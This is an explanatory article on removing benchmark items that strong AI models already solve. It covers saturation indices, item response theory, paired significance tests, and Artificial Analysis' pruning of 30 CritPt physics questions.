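# Removing benchmark items that strong models already solve

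## What is a benchmark item, and when has a benchmark reached its ceiling?

In artificial intelligence, a benchmark is a fixed collection of problems with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers use it to compare models, and developers and regulators cite the scores as evidence of what the models can do. As models improve, more of the problems become easy for all the strong ones, and their scores cluster near the top. One common response is to drop the problems that every strong model already solves. In October 2026, for instance, the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) updated its knowledge benchmark, AA-Omniscience. It removed "saturated" questions and those it had made public, added new ones, and revised others that were ambiguous or wrong.

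### One program, five bugs, three models

An item is one problem in a benchmark, scored separately. Suppose the item is a short program in which the designer has planted five bugs, and the task is to review the program and report them all. The designer runs three models on it, called the reference panel, whose results decide whether the item stays. Language models usually generate text with some randomness, so a model that does well once may do badly the next time. The designer therefore gives each model four attempts, or independent runs, at the item. The table shows how many bugs each model found.

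| Model | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 | Attempt 4 | Attempts that found all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 of 4 |
| B | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 3 of 4 |
| C | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 1 of 4 |

An attempt has full recall if the model finds every target in the item, here all five bugs. Full recall doesn't account for false alarms, so the grader needs another rule against flagging every line of the program. If the designer counts only full recall as success, the natural estimate of each model's pass@1, the probability of solving the item on a single attempt, is 1.00 for A, 0.75 for B and 0.25 for C. If the designer instead gives credit for the share of bugs found, the models score 100%, 95% and 80%, and C looks much closer to the others.

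All three models solved the item at least once, so a designer who requires only one success in four attempts (a standard known as pass@4) would count it as solved by all three and might remove it. But C fails three times in four, which anyone choosing between A and C would want to know. It therefore makes sense to reserve the term "unanimously solved item" for one that every model in the panel solved on every attempt, a definition that excludes this item.

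Real evaluations sometimes include both figures. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts audited six physics benchmarks and corrected the faults they found. On every corrected set, the model GPT-5.6 Sol solved more than 90% of the problems at least once in four attempts. Its average single-attempt accuracy was close to 90% on every set except the physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a large collection of expert-level questions.

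### A solved item is not a saturated benchmark

A benchmark can contain many items that every model solves and still be far from its ceiling. *AutoformBench* (2026) tests whether models can translate advanced textbook mathematics into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. All nine models solved 129 of its 341 tasks (38%), none solved 59, and only some solved the other 153. The best model solved 281, or 82%. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026), which covers Indian financial regulation, found a similar proportion, with all twelve models correctly answering 143 of the 406 questions (35%).

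In principle, a benchmark can also be near its ceiling without containing any item that every strong model solves. For example, twenty models could each score 95% and each fail a different twentieth of the items. Each item would then be failed by exactly one model. In practice, strong models tend to fail the same items, so high scores and items that every model solves usually occur together, but a designer still has to check the scores as well as the items to know whether a benchmark has reached its ceiling.

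Some researchers use a score threshold to decide when a benchmark has reached its ceiling. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) compares 41 models at recognising what a user's request is for, and treats a benchmark as saturated once more than half of the models exceed 80% accuracy. The dataset SNIPS is saturated by that rule, since 32 of the models pass the mark, including BLOOM-7B, which scores 91.4% there and very poorly elsewhere. The rule seems right about SNIPS but doesn't work well for benchmarks in general. Models at 82%, 88% and 96% on several thousand items are easy to tell apart, and models bunched at 60% may not be. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) accordingly rejects a raw score threshold as a universal criterion.

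*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are approaching the highest level the benchmark seems to allow. If the top models are indistinguishable but still well short of that level, the benchmark has stagnated. The definition leaves out human performance because models can overtake people and still differ measurably from one another.

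Stagnation can end when a new kind of model spreads the scores out again. In conference slides under the same title, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) give the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, as an example of a benchmark where models can cluster well below the ceiling until this happens. A saturated benchmark has little room for scores to spread out again, because the best models already solve nearly all of its items.

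### The saturation index, step by step

Akhtar and colleagues quantify the definition using the five highest scores on a benchmark's leaderboard, written as fractions from $s_1$ (the best) to $s_5$.

They begin with the uncertainty in a score. A score is an average over a limited number of items, and another set of items of the same kind would have produced a slightly different average. For $n$ items marked right or wrong, the usual standard error is $\sqrt{s(1-s)/n}$. Akhtar and colleagues replace $n$ with a smaller "effective size", $n_{\text{eff}} = n^{0.5}$, and combine the errors of the best and fifth-best scores:

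$$SE_\Delta = \sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1)}{n_{\text{eff}}} + \frac{s_5(1-s_5)}{n_{\text{eff}}}}$$

Next they divide the gap between the first and fifth scores by this error to get a normalised range, $R = (s_1 - s_5)/SE_\Delta$. A small $R$ means the gap is no bigger than noise would produce. The saturation index is $\exp(-R^2)$, which equals 1 when the top five scores are identical and falls towards 0 as they spread out. An index of 0.9 or more counts as very high saturation, 0.7 to 0.9 as high, 0.3 to 0.7 as moderate, 0.01 to 0.3 as low, and anything smaller as very low.

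On a 400-item benchmark where the best model scores 95% and the fifth-best scores 93%, the two $s(1-s)$ terms are 0.0475 and 0.0651, which add up to 0.1126. The effective size is the square root of 400, or 20.

| | Effective size (20) | True size (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of the difference | 0.075 | 0.017 |
| Normalised range $R$ | 0.27 | 1.19 |
| Saturation index | 0.93 | 0.24 |
| Band | very high | low |

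With the same five models and the same 400 items, a benchmark comes out as either badly saturated or fairly healthy, depending on which size goes into the formula. Using the true size makes $R$ larger by a factor of $n^{1/4}$, which is about 4.5 for 400 items and about 7 for 2,500.

Akhtar and colleagues shrink $n$ because their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and with the true size, the largest would have standard errors so small that they would hardly ever count as saturated. The textbook formula also leaves out other kinds of noise, such as prompt wording or grader quirks. But that noise is no reason to use a square root in particular, and the results can be odd. On Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 questions, the top five models in their data were 11.4 percentage points apart. The effective size gives $R = 1.23$, below the 1.96 that the paper offers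 as a 95% test for telling models apart, while the true size gives about 8.7. It seems unlikely that a gap this large over so many questions is within the noise.

When Akhtar and colleagues switched to the true size in a sensitivity check, the ranking of benchmarks by saturation barely changed (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 11 of the 60 benchmarks (18.3%) stayed in the same band. Most of the others moved to a neighbouring one. So the index is decent evidence that one benchmark is more saturated than another, but weak evidence that any given benchmark has passed a particular threshold.

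The bands also need some care in the other direction. In the 400-item example, the true size gives "low" saturation, yet an $R$ of 1.19 falls short of 1.96, so a 95% test would still fail to separate the best model from the fifth. The formula also treats the two scores as if they came from separate sets of items, when both models attempted the same 400. The best model failed 20 and the fifth-best 28. If the 28 include all of the 20, the best model solved all eight items on which the two disagree. If the models were equally good, a split this uneven would have a probability of only about 0.008. If they share no failures, the split is 28 to 20, and the probability of a gap at least that large is about 0.3. Heavy overlap seems more realistic. In the median pair of models on *AutoformBench*, the higher-scoring model missed only two of the tasks that the lower-scoring one solved. An index computed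 from leaderboard totals can't account for this overlap, so it will tend to understate how well a benchmark separates its top models.

### Where the ceiling is

Another weakness of the index is that it uses the best score so far as the ceiling, so the top models are near the ceiling by construction. The index therefore measures how tightly they cluster. MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, has an index of 0.92, and its top five models score between 98.2% and 99.2%. LiveBench, whose designers regularly refresh its questions, has an index of 0.99, but its top models score only around 79%. Both fall in the "very high saturation" band, although only MATH-500 is nearly solved and Akhtar and colleagues themselves describe LiveBench as a case of stagnation.

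In *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, Majumdar (2026) applied the same index to different types of task and found the same two patterns. The mathematics benchmarks with high saturation all had near-perfect top scores. Most writing benchmarks had top scores well below the maximum, and all but one of them showed high saturation. Majumdar suggests that writing tasks have a permanent limit because a good answer depends partly on taste, which the prompt doesn't contain. If so, top scores on some benchmarks that look stagnated are already as high as they will go.

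A benchmark's ceiling can also be below 100% simply because some items are defective. The coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro takes its tasks from real software projects, and the best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, then estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, some because their tests rejected correct solutions and others because their tests accepted incomplete ones. That leaves only about 70% of the tasks sound, so a model that passes 80.3% must be passing some broken ones, and nobody can determine the true ceiling from the scores. The re-grading in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* found the same problem. Faults in the benchmarks accounted for 63% of the error cases it audited, and had hidden how close the models were to the ceiling.

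### How common saturation is, and what predicts it

Akhtar and colleagues computed the index for 60 text benchmarks. They drew most of them from developers' model reports published between January 2022 and November 2025, generally requiring a benchmark to appear in at least five reports. They added others to fill gaps such as multilingual tests. A team of 23 researchers recorded 14 properties of each benchmark, including its age, its number of items and who wrote them. The index was high or very high for 29 benchmarks, and very high for 14 of those. Using the true size can only raise $R$, so it could only have lowered these counts. Some of the 29 are stagnated rather than saturated by the paper's definition.

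In a single regression that included these properties, age and test size were the most consistent predictors, with older benchmarks more saturated and larger ones less so. The evidence on age is weaker than this suggests. When age was considered alone, the share of saturated benchmarks rose from 42.9% among those under two years old to 54.5% among those over five, but the trend was not statistically significant. After adjusting for age, saturation was also not significantly associated with citation counts ($p = 0.12$), citation growth ($p = 0.37$) or how often developers' reports included the benchmark ($p = 0.73$). The result for test size comes partly from the formula itself, because more items mean a smaller standard error, which raises $R$ and lowers the index even if the scores stay the same.

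The finding that has attracted the most attention concerns private test sets, whose designers keep the questions secret so that they can't leak into training data. The paper reports no meaningful difference between public and private benchmarks, and Akhtar and Reuel list the protective effect of private sets as a myth. But the sample held 56 public benchmarks and only four private ones, which is too few to detect anything short of an enormous effect. The study detected no protection, but it didn't show that there is none. Its failure to find an effect of answer format is stronger evidence, since it compares 28 multiple-choice and similar benchmarks with 31 open-ended ones of similar age. Benchmarks written by experts did seem to take longer to reach their ceiling, though a benchmark's age is confounded with who wrote it.

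### Measuring the same loss with headroom

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Health Index*, collected the scores that developers reported for 117 models on 158 benchmarks. They rated each benchmark on discrimination, resistance to saturation and adoption, giving the three roughly equal weight.

Their discrimination measure combines the share of model pairs whose scores differ by more than 2% of the observed range with the distance between the 10th and 90th percentile scores. Their measure of resistance to saturation is based mostly on headroom, which is 100% minus the average score, with stronger models counting for more. One fifth of the measure is the headroom projected to remain after another 30 days of improvement at the recent rate. Humanity's Last Exam scores 0.63 on resistance and ranks first overall. GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, scores 0.09 and ranks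 140th, and the general-knowledge test MMLU scores 0.12 and ranks 126th.

Unlike the saturation index, headroom distinguishes a cluster of scores at 79% from one at 99%. It assumes that 100% is attainable, which defective items can rule out. The discrimination measure is cruder. It covers every model with a reported score, so a benchmark can do well by separating weak models from strong ones even if the best five are tied. Its threshold also shrinks as the scores converge. If all the models lie within ten points, the threshold is 0.2 of a point. A single item on a 400-item benchmark is worth 0.25 of a point, so any two models that differ by one item would count as separated.

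Both measures also depend on developers continuing to publish scores, and many have stopped doing so for the older benchmarks. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found no reported MMLU or MATH-500 results for GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5. It warns against treating a missing score as proof of saturation, since developers may also omit a benchmark because of its cost or for strategic reasons.

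## Why does an item every model solves say nothing about which model is better?

If two models both solve an item, nobody can tell from that result which is better, and running ten more models that also solve it doesn't help. There are at least three ways to make this precise, all of which assume that each item is marked right or wrong. They agree that an item every model solves doesn't help to compare those models, but they differ on how much an item that almost every model solves does. None of them implies that deleting easy items makes a benchmark better for telling models apart.

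### No variance, no correlation

Examiners have long checked their test questions with a set of simple statistics known as classical item analysis. The University of Washington's *Understanding Item Analyses*, a guide for instructors, describes the two main ones. An item's difficulty is the percentage of students who get it right, so a higher number means an easier item. Its discrimination is the correlation between students' results on the item and their total scores on the other items.

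If $p$ is the proportion of models that solve an item, the variance of their results is $p(1-p)$. This is 0.25 when half of them solve it, 0.09 when 90% do and zero when all do. The variance is proportional to the number of pairs of models that the item separates. If $k$ of $N$ models solve the item, it separates $k(N-k)$ pairs, which equals $N^2p(1-p)$. For example, a panel of 12 models contains 66 pairs. An item that six models solve separates 36 of those pairs, one that eleven solve separates 11, and one that all twelve solve separates none.

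If every model solves an item, the correlation between the item's results and the models' ability, called its discrimination, is undefined. A correlation is a covariance divided by the product of two standard deviations, and here the covariance and the standard deviation of the item's results are both zero. A correlation of zero would instead mean that the results vary but have no linear relationship with ability. The item might still separate a weaker group of models very well.

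Items that nearly every model solves have a different problem. If eleven of twelve models solve an item, its correlation with overall performance depends on which model failed. The item looks good if the weakest model failed, but the correlation is negative if the strongest did, which the guide treats as a possible sign of a wrong answer key. One unlucky attempt can change the result. The guide calls item statistics tentative because they depend on the type and number of students, and twelve models is a very small sample.

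### A likelihood ratio of one

In Bayesian terms, the likelihood ratio measures how much a result should shift someone's belief about which model is better. It is the probability of the result if model A is better, divided by its probability if model B is better. Suppose the better model has a 95% chance of solving an item of a certain kind, the worse one has an 85% chance, and their successes are independent.

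| Result on one item | Probability if A is better | Probability if B is better | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both solve it | 0.8075 | 0.8075 | 1 |
| Only A solves it | 0.1425 | 0.0425 | 3.35 |
| Only B solves it | 0.0425 | 0.1425 | 0.30 |
| Neither solves it | 0.0075 | 0.0075 | 1 |

Evidence from separate items multiplies, so 60 items that both models solve contribute a factor of $1^{60} = 1$. Items that neither model solves don't help choose between the two either, but a designer has reason to keep them because later models may solve some of them.

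The ratio is exactly 1 because the two hypotheses differ only in which model has which solve rate. Joint successes are evidence on other questions, such as how large the gap is. If the weaker model solved only 50% of these items, both models would succeed on an item with probability 0.475 rather than 0.8075. Each joint success therefore favours the smaller gap by a factor of 1.7, but it is not evidence of which model is ahead.

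### Fisher information

Item response theory (IRT) estimates the ability of the test-takers and the properties of the items together. In its two-parameter form, a model with ability $\theta$ solves an item with probability

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

Here $b$ is the item's difficulty, measured on the same scale as ability, and $a$ is its discrimination, which controls how steeply the chance of success rises with ability. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is one half.

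The Fisher information of the item is $I = a^2P(1-P)$. It measures roughly how much one result on the item should narrow the estimate of $\theta$. The factor $P(1-P)$ has the same form as the classical variance, but here it applies to a single model of known ability rather than to a whole panel. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) tabulates success probabilities for several values of $a$. The matching values of Fisher information are as follows.

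| Ability minus difficulty | $P$ when $a = 1$ | Information, $a = 0.5$ | Information, $a = 1$ | Information, $a = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.063 | 0.250 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.059 | 0.197 | 0.420 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.049 | 0.105 | 0.071 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.037 | 0.045 | 0.010 |

With $a = 1$, an item's information falls from 0.25 when a model's ability equals the item's difficulty to about 0.045 when its ability is three units higher. Information adds up across items, and the standard error of an ability estimate is roughly one over the square root of the total. The standard error is therefore 0.2 with a hundred items at the model's own level and 0.47 with a hundred items three units easier. Reaching 0.2 with the easier items would take about 550 of them.

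The last column shows that the item with $a = 2$ is the most informative of the three when it matches the model's ability and the least informative when it is three units too easy. A model's chance of solving a sharp item rises from near zero to near one over a narrow range of ability, so the item also becomes obsolete fastest as models improve.

Unlike the other two arguments, the one from Fisher information never gives exactly zero, because Fisher information averages over the results that might occur, whereas the likelihood ratio concerns a result that has already occurred. A model with a 95.3% chance of solving an item still fails about one attempt in twenty, and that failure would be informative. After the whole panel has solved an item, the data can't determine its difficulty. A lower $b$ always makes the observed successes more probable, so the best-fitting value is minus infinity.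 A prior distribution for difficulty keeps the estimate finite, but the estimate then comes largely from the prior.

For this reason, researchers often drop such items before fitting. Arkoudas and Batzoglou drop every item that all models solved or all failed. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, collected answers from 114 models to 20,986 items and dropped 1,685 (8%) because every generative model gave the same answer. Most of these answers were correct, and a large share were to safety questions. Land and Bikel analysed the smaller all-wrong group separately, since the answer key may be wrong when every model disagrees with it.

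How informative an item is also depends on the model taking it. Arkoudas and Batzoglou give the example of a proof-writing item with $a = 1.53$ and $b = 1.19$. Its information is about 0.58 for a model with ability 1.2, roughly the level of Gemini 3, and less than 0.08 for one with ability −1.0, roughly the level of Grok-3. An easy item measures the weaker model better.

### What removal does to a comparison of two models

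Suppose model A solves 90 of 100 items and model B solves 85. Both solve 82, A alone solves 8, B alone solves 3, and neither solves the remaining 7. The designer then drops 60 of the 82 that both solve. A now solves 30 of the 40 items left, or 75%, and B solves 25, or 62.5%. The gap has grown from 5 percentage points to 12.5.

Removing $k$ unanimously solved items from $n$ changes only the denominator of each gap between panel models, so every gap grows by a factor of $n/(n-k)$. Here that factor is 100/40, or 2.5. The order of the models and the relative sizes of the gaps stay the same.

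McNemar's test, which compares two models' right-or-wrong results on the same items, is the natural way to judge whether A's lead could be luck. If the models are equally good, each item on which they disagree is equally likely to favour either one, so the 11 disagreements behave like 11 tosses of a fair coin. A split at least as uneven as 8 to 3 then has a probability of 0.23, which is weak evidence that A is better. The test doesn't use the items on which the models agree, so deleting 60 of them doesn't change the result.

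This is standard practice in model comparisons. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), which compares a Yiddish language model with a version of Llama, excludes the items on which both models are right or both are wrong as "uninformative". *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses an approximate version of the test. If $b$ and $c$ now stand for the two counts of disagreements, its statistic is

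$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c}$$

For 8 and 3 this is 16/11, or 1.45, which again gives a probability of about 0.23. The number of shared successes doesn't matter. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an example in which two methods attempt 20 problems and disagree on nine, which split 8 to 1. The exact probability is 0.04, so those 20 problems are stronger evidence of a difference than the 100 items here.

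Deleting the items does change the result of an unpaired test, as the table shows. Like the saturation index, this test doesn't account for both models having attempted the same items.

| Items kept | A | B | Gap in points | Unpaired $z$ | McNemar probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 90% | 85% | 5 | 1.07 | 0.23 |
| 40, after dropping 60 that both solve | 75% | 62.5% | 12.5 | 1.22 | 0.23 |
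| 18, after dropping all 82 that both solve | 44.4% | 16.7% | 27.8 | 1.90 | 0.23 |
| 11, after also dropping the 7 that neither solves | 72.7% | 27.3% | 45.5 | 2.39 | 0.23 |

By the last row, $z$ has passed 1.96, the usual 5% significance threshold, although nobody has run any new attempts. The unpaired formula overstates the noise on the full set, where the models' results overlap, and understates it on the last 11 items, where every success for one model is a failure for the other.

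Measures of benchmark health can improve in the same artificial way. If A and B were the best and fifth-best models on a leaderboard, the saturation index of Akhtar and colleagues would fall from 0.89 on all 100 items to 0.43 on the 18. The benchmark would go from high to moderate saturation, even though the evidence about the two models would not change.

Both the 5-point gap and the 12.5-point gap are correct, but they are measured on different mixtures of tasks. Someone whose work resembles the original mixture should expect a gap closer to 5 points.

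### What removal gains

The strongest reason to remove items is that it saves money and computing time. *MetaEval* (Wang, Wu and colleagues) cites estimates of more than $10,000 to run one model through the HELM suite of benchmarks, and 4,000 hours of GPU time for a multilingual version of MMLU-Pro. The savings could be large, because in *MMGist* (Yuan, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) models averaged above 90% accuracy on almost half of 23,250 vision-language items.

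Removal also makes score differences easier to see on a chart. Scores of 75% and 62.5% are easier to tell apart than 90% and 85%, and removal helps even more when the original scores are 99.1% and 98.7%. But readers may mistake the wider gap for stronger evidence.

The most important gain from dropping items is that it frees the budget to run better ones. Suppose the designer replaces the 60 dropped items with 60 new ones that resemble the 40 still in the benchmark. Those 40 produced 11 disagreements, so the new ones should produce 16 or 17 more. If the new disagreements split between the models in about the same proportion, the total becomes roughly 20 to 8, and the McNemar probability falls from 0.23 to 0.04. This stronger evidence comes from the new items rather than from the deletion itself.

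A designer who only wants to save money can shrink a benchmark without changing its scale. *ZipBench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) groups items that models tend to get right and wrong together, and keeps one item from each group. It runs six models on the full benchmark, builds artificial "models" from majority votes among the six, and fits an IRT-style formula to all the results that places similar items close together. Each remaining item is weighted by the size of its group, so one easy item can stand in for dozens.

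The compact versions therefore estimate the original score. Huang and colleagues cut MMLU from 14,042 items to 446 and estimated the full score with an average error of 1.7 percentage points on models they hadn't used to build the short version. Across more than 100 benchmarks, the rank correlation with the full versions averaged about 0.98. Replacing 60 easy items with one that has a weight of 60 keeps most of the saving, and a model that scored 90% still scores about 90%. But one unexpected failure on that item lowers the score as much as 60 failures did before.

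### What IRT studies of benchmarks have found

*Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applied IRT to the results of 12 models on 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks, including MMLU, GSM8K and the graduate-level science test GPQA Diamond. Eight of the models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5, performed well at the time. Zhou and colleagues added four weak models because strong models alone would have solved most of the items, which would have hidden the differences between benchmarks.

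Their method, PSN-IRT, trains two neural networks together. One estimates each model's ability. The other estimates four parameters for each item: difficulty, discrimination, a floor $c$ for lucky guesses, and a ceiling $d$ on the success rate of even the ablest model. The information formula becomes

$$I = \frac{a^2(P-c)^2(d-P)^2}{(d-c)^2P(1-P)}$$

which reduces to $a^2P(1-P)$ when $c = 0$ and $d = 1$.

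The estimated difficulty of the items rarely exceeded 1.0, while the ability of the best models was well above 3.0. For an item with $a = 1$, no guessing and no ceiling, information falls to 42% of its maximum when a model's ability is two units above the item's difficulty. Most items were much easier than the hardest ones, so the margin was usually larger.

Zhou and colleagues then selected the 1,000 items with the highest Fisher information and compared the resulting ranking of models with one based on human preferences. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings order every pair of models the same way and −1 when they order every pair oppositely. Among the strong models, tau was 0.90 for the selected items and only 0.24 for the full set. The apparent improvement rests on very few models. The figures fit a comparison of seven models, or 21 pairs, in which the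 selected items ordered one pair differently from the human-preference ranking and the full set ordered eight differently.

Selecting the 1,000 items with the highest discrimination instead gave the strong models scores with a variance of zero to four decimal places. Those items separated strong models from weak ones very sharply but couldn't separate the strong models from each other. An item with excellent discrimination can therefore still be useless for a particular comparison.

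PSN-IRT also has to estimate four parameters for each item from only 12 right-or-wrong results, one per model. Only 4,096 patterns of 12 results are possible, so the great majority of the 41,871 items must share a pattern with others. The network receives each item's identifier but not its text, so the data give no basis for preferring one item over another with the same pattern. Refitting on random subsets of the items gave parameters that correlated between 0.74 and 0.95 with the originals. This is some evidence that the estimates are stable, but it doesn't test what would happen with a different 12 models.

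*Laplace-PSN-IRT* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) examined how uncertain these estimates are, using the same 12 models and 29,309 of the items. The method puts a bell-shaped distribution around the estimates of ability and difficulty without changing the trained networks. Mandujano Reyes then counted the items with almost no Fisher information (less than 0.0001) at several levels of ability.

| Ability level among the 12 models | Near-zero items, using single best estimates | Near-zero items, averaging over uncertain difficulty |
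|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 70.2% | 9.3% |
| 25th percentile | 20.9% | 0.0% |
| Median | 44.4% | 0.0% |
| 75th percentile | 63.4% | 0.01% |
| Highest | 88.0% | 6.5% |

In the middle column, which doesn't allow for error in the items' difficulty, 88% of the items provide almost no information about a model as good as the best one. Most of these items gain at least a little information once the calculation allows for that error, which matters here because 12 results give a poor estimate of how easy an item is. Items that the whole panel solved still can't rank the panel, but it is risky to conclude from a fitted difficulty that an item will be useless for all future models.

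The choice of items was also unstable. The rank correlation between the two versions of Fisher information was 0.28 at the 25th percentile of ability and −0.40 at the 75th, so near the top of the ability range, items ranked high by one version tended to rank low by the other. Neither version reliably beat random selection at recovering the full benchmark's ranking. With 1,000 items scored by plain accuracy, tau was 0.69 for the best-estimate version and 0.87 for the averaged one, compared with about 0.89 for random items. Mandujano Reyes notes that this comparison is somewhat unfair to both versions, because the target ranking came from the same fitted formula and almost any reasonable sample will recover it. Zhou and colleagues tested against a human-preference ranking, which was more independent, but Mandujano Reyes couldn't reconstruct it.

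The paper also reports that its method separated only 2 of the 66 pairs of models with more than 95% probability, which is harder to believe. The method's margins of error for ability seem far too wide. With 29,309 items, even a one-point difference in accuracy should be detectable, and these 12 models ranged from small 2023 systems to some of the best of late 2024. Mandujano Reyes checked that the method predicts individual answers with reasonable calibration, but that doesn't show that the margins for ability are the right width.

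### Do rankings survive pruning?

Dropping items that every model in the reference panel solves can't change how those models rank. The effect on models outside the panel is uncertain, as is the effect of looser filters that also remove items some models fail.

*Improving Model Evaluation using SMART Filtering of Benchmark Datasets* (2024) tested the first of these. Its filter counts an item as easy if seven leading open models all answer it correctly, each with a confidence above 0.8. It then discards a random 90% of the easy items and keeps the rest so that later models can still be checked on them. Together with the procedure's other steps, this removed 68.9% of the science benchmark ARC and 43% of MMLU. Across 29 models, Kendall's tau between the rankings before and after filtering was between 0.951 and 0.978, which means that only about four to ten of the 406 pairs of models changed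 places.

Wang and colleagues used results from 213 models on five benchmarks, fitting their method to 80% of the models and testing it on the rest. They measured an item's discrimination by how much more strongly a model that has learned the material favors the correct answer than a model that hasn't. They grouped items with similar properties and kept one from each group to form a small subset called metaBench. In the best case, 2.5% of the items in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, predicted a model's full score with an average error of 1.2 percentage points.

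An error of that size hardly matters when the models' scores span 50 points, but it can easily reverse the order of two models that are one point apart. A high rank correlation doesn't rule out such reversals, because most pairs in a large, varied set of models are easy to order.

Wang and colleagues also kept every item and weighted it by its discrimination. On MMLU-Pro and ARC-Challenge, the top six models kept their places. On MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning, all of the top ten moved, two of them by five places. Deleting low-discrimination items is a cruder version of the same weighting, so a filter that removes more than the items every model solves can change which model ranks first.

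## How many models and attempts does it take to call an item solved?

A designer has to estimate a model's true success rate on an item from a few attempts, so an item can look solved by luck. Suppose three models have true success rates of 100%, 90% and 60%. If each attempts the item once, there is a 54% chance (1 × 0.9 × 0.6) that all three succeed and the item looks equally easy for them, even though one model fails it 40% of the time. The chance that all three succeed on every attempt falls to 29% over two rounds and 4.6% over five, so a few more rounds will usually expose the difference.

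The damage to a benchmark depends on how many such items it has. Suppose the three models always solve 40 of its 100 items, and the other 60 are like the one above. One round would produce about 72 unanimously solved items, but two of the models sometimes fail 32 of those (45%). Five rounds would leave about 43 unanimously solved items, including only three that those two models sometimes fail.

### What a run of successes can rule out

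If a model fails an item with probability $f$ and its attempts are independent, the chance of $n$ successes in a row is $(1-f)^n$. The upper 95% confidence limit on the failure rate is the value of $f$ that makes this chance exactly 5%:

$$(1-f)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad f = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Attempts, all successful | Upper 95% limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
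| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 35 | 8.2% |
| 59 | 5.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

A single success is compatible with almost any failure rate. If a model solves an item on all $n$ attempts, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is close to $3/n$ once $n$ exceeds about ten, so halving that limit takes about twice as many attempts.

The limit is a pessimistic figure rather than a best guess. If every success rate from 0 to 1 seemed equally likely beforehand, the expected failure rate after $n$ straight successes would be $1/(n+2)$, which is 14% after five attempts and 2.7% after 35. The 95% means that an item with a failure rate above the limit had less than a 5% chance of a clean record, not that 95% of the items with clean records have failure rates below the limit. If a benchmark has many items just above the limit, quite a few will still have clean records.

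Designers usually reach a number like 35 by pooling attempts across models, for example five attempts from each of seven models. The formula then assumes that all seven models have the same failure rate, which is rarely true. If each model makes the same number of attempts, the limit still holds for the panel's average failure rate, because unequal rates make a run with no failures less likely than equal rates with the same average. But it doesn't hold for each model separately. Six perfect models and one that fails 40% of the time have an average failure rate of 5.7%, and they would produce 35 straight successes about 8% of the time. Each model's own five attempts only limit its failure rate to 45%. Attempts per model therefore matter more than the total when a designer wants to know whether an item separates the models.

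### The 30 questions dropped from CritPt

CritPt is a set of research-level physics problems. According to *Intelligence Benchmarking*, Artificial Analysis' description of its methods, version 2 contains 70 challenges that the benchmark's creators and other physicists revised to correct errors and underspecified statements. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis added it to the Intelligence Index, a weighted average of nine benchmarks. The index leaves out the 30 challenges that seven frontier models had solved in all five attempts and counts the other 40.

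Each dropped question therefore has 35 successes and no failures, which gives the limits above of 8.2% for the panel's average failure rate and 45% for any one model. Artificial Analysis chose the 30 questions because they had no failures, so their combined record of 1,050 straight successes was guaranteed and can't be used to lower the 8.2% limit to 0.3%.

The table converts the October scores on the 40 questions into scores on all 70, assuming that each model solves the other 30 every time. For example, 72% of 40 is 28.8, and adding 30 gives 58.8 out of 70, or 84%.

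| Model | Score on the 40 questions | Implied score on all 70 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 72% | 84% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 69% | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 61% | 78% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 45% | 69% |

The 11-point gap between GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 shrinks to about six points on all 70 items. The implied scores are upper bounds, since a model may fail some of the 30 removed items. If Kimi K3.1 Pro solved those only 90% of the time, its score on all 70 would be 64%.

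Removing the questions doesn't save any computing time. Artificial Analysis still runs every model five times on all 70 questions, so 150 of each model's 350 attempts don't count towards the index. It also reports the 70-question score as a separate evaluation. This is useful because attempts made after the selection fairly test whether the 30 removed questions are as easy as they looked.

Whether an item counts as solved also depends on the testing conditions. Artificial Analysis' *CritPt Benchmark* page keeps results for the original version, which tests models without an agent harness, the software that lets a model use tools over many turns. The best score there is 35.7%, equivalent to 25 of the 70 questions, so no model could have solved 30 of them on every attempt. In version 2, models can run Python code and take up to 50 turns, and the questions are cleaner. Comparing scores between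 the two versions doesn't show how much each change affected the results.

Requiring 35 successes out of 35 also makes the result very sensitive to grading errors. If a grader rejected a random 2% of correct answers, a question that all seven models always answer correctly would have only a 49% chance of being graded correct all 35 times. In November 2026 Artificial Analysis adopted a more robust version of the CritPt grader and regraded every model. The scores in the table predate that change, and the list of 40 questions is fixed. A model also scores zero if it runs out of turns without submitting an answer, or if a provider's safety filter blocks the answer. Some of the 40 questions may therefore have stayed in the set for reasons that have little to do with physics.

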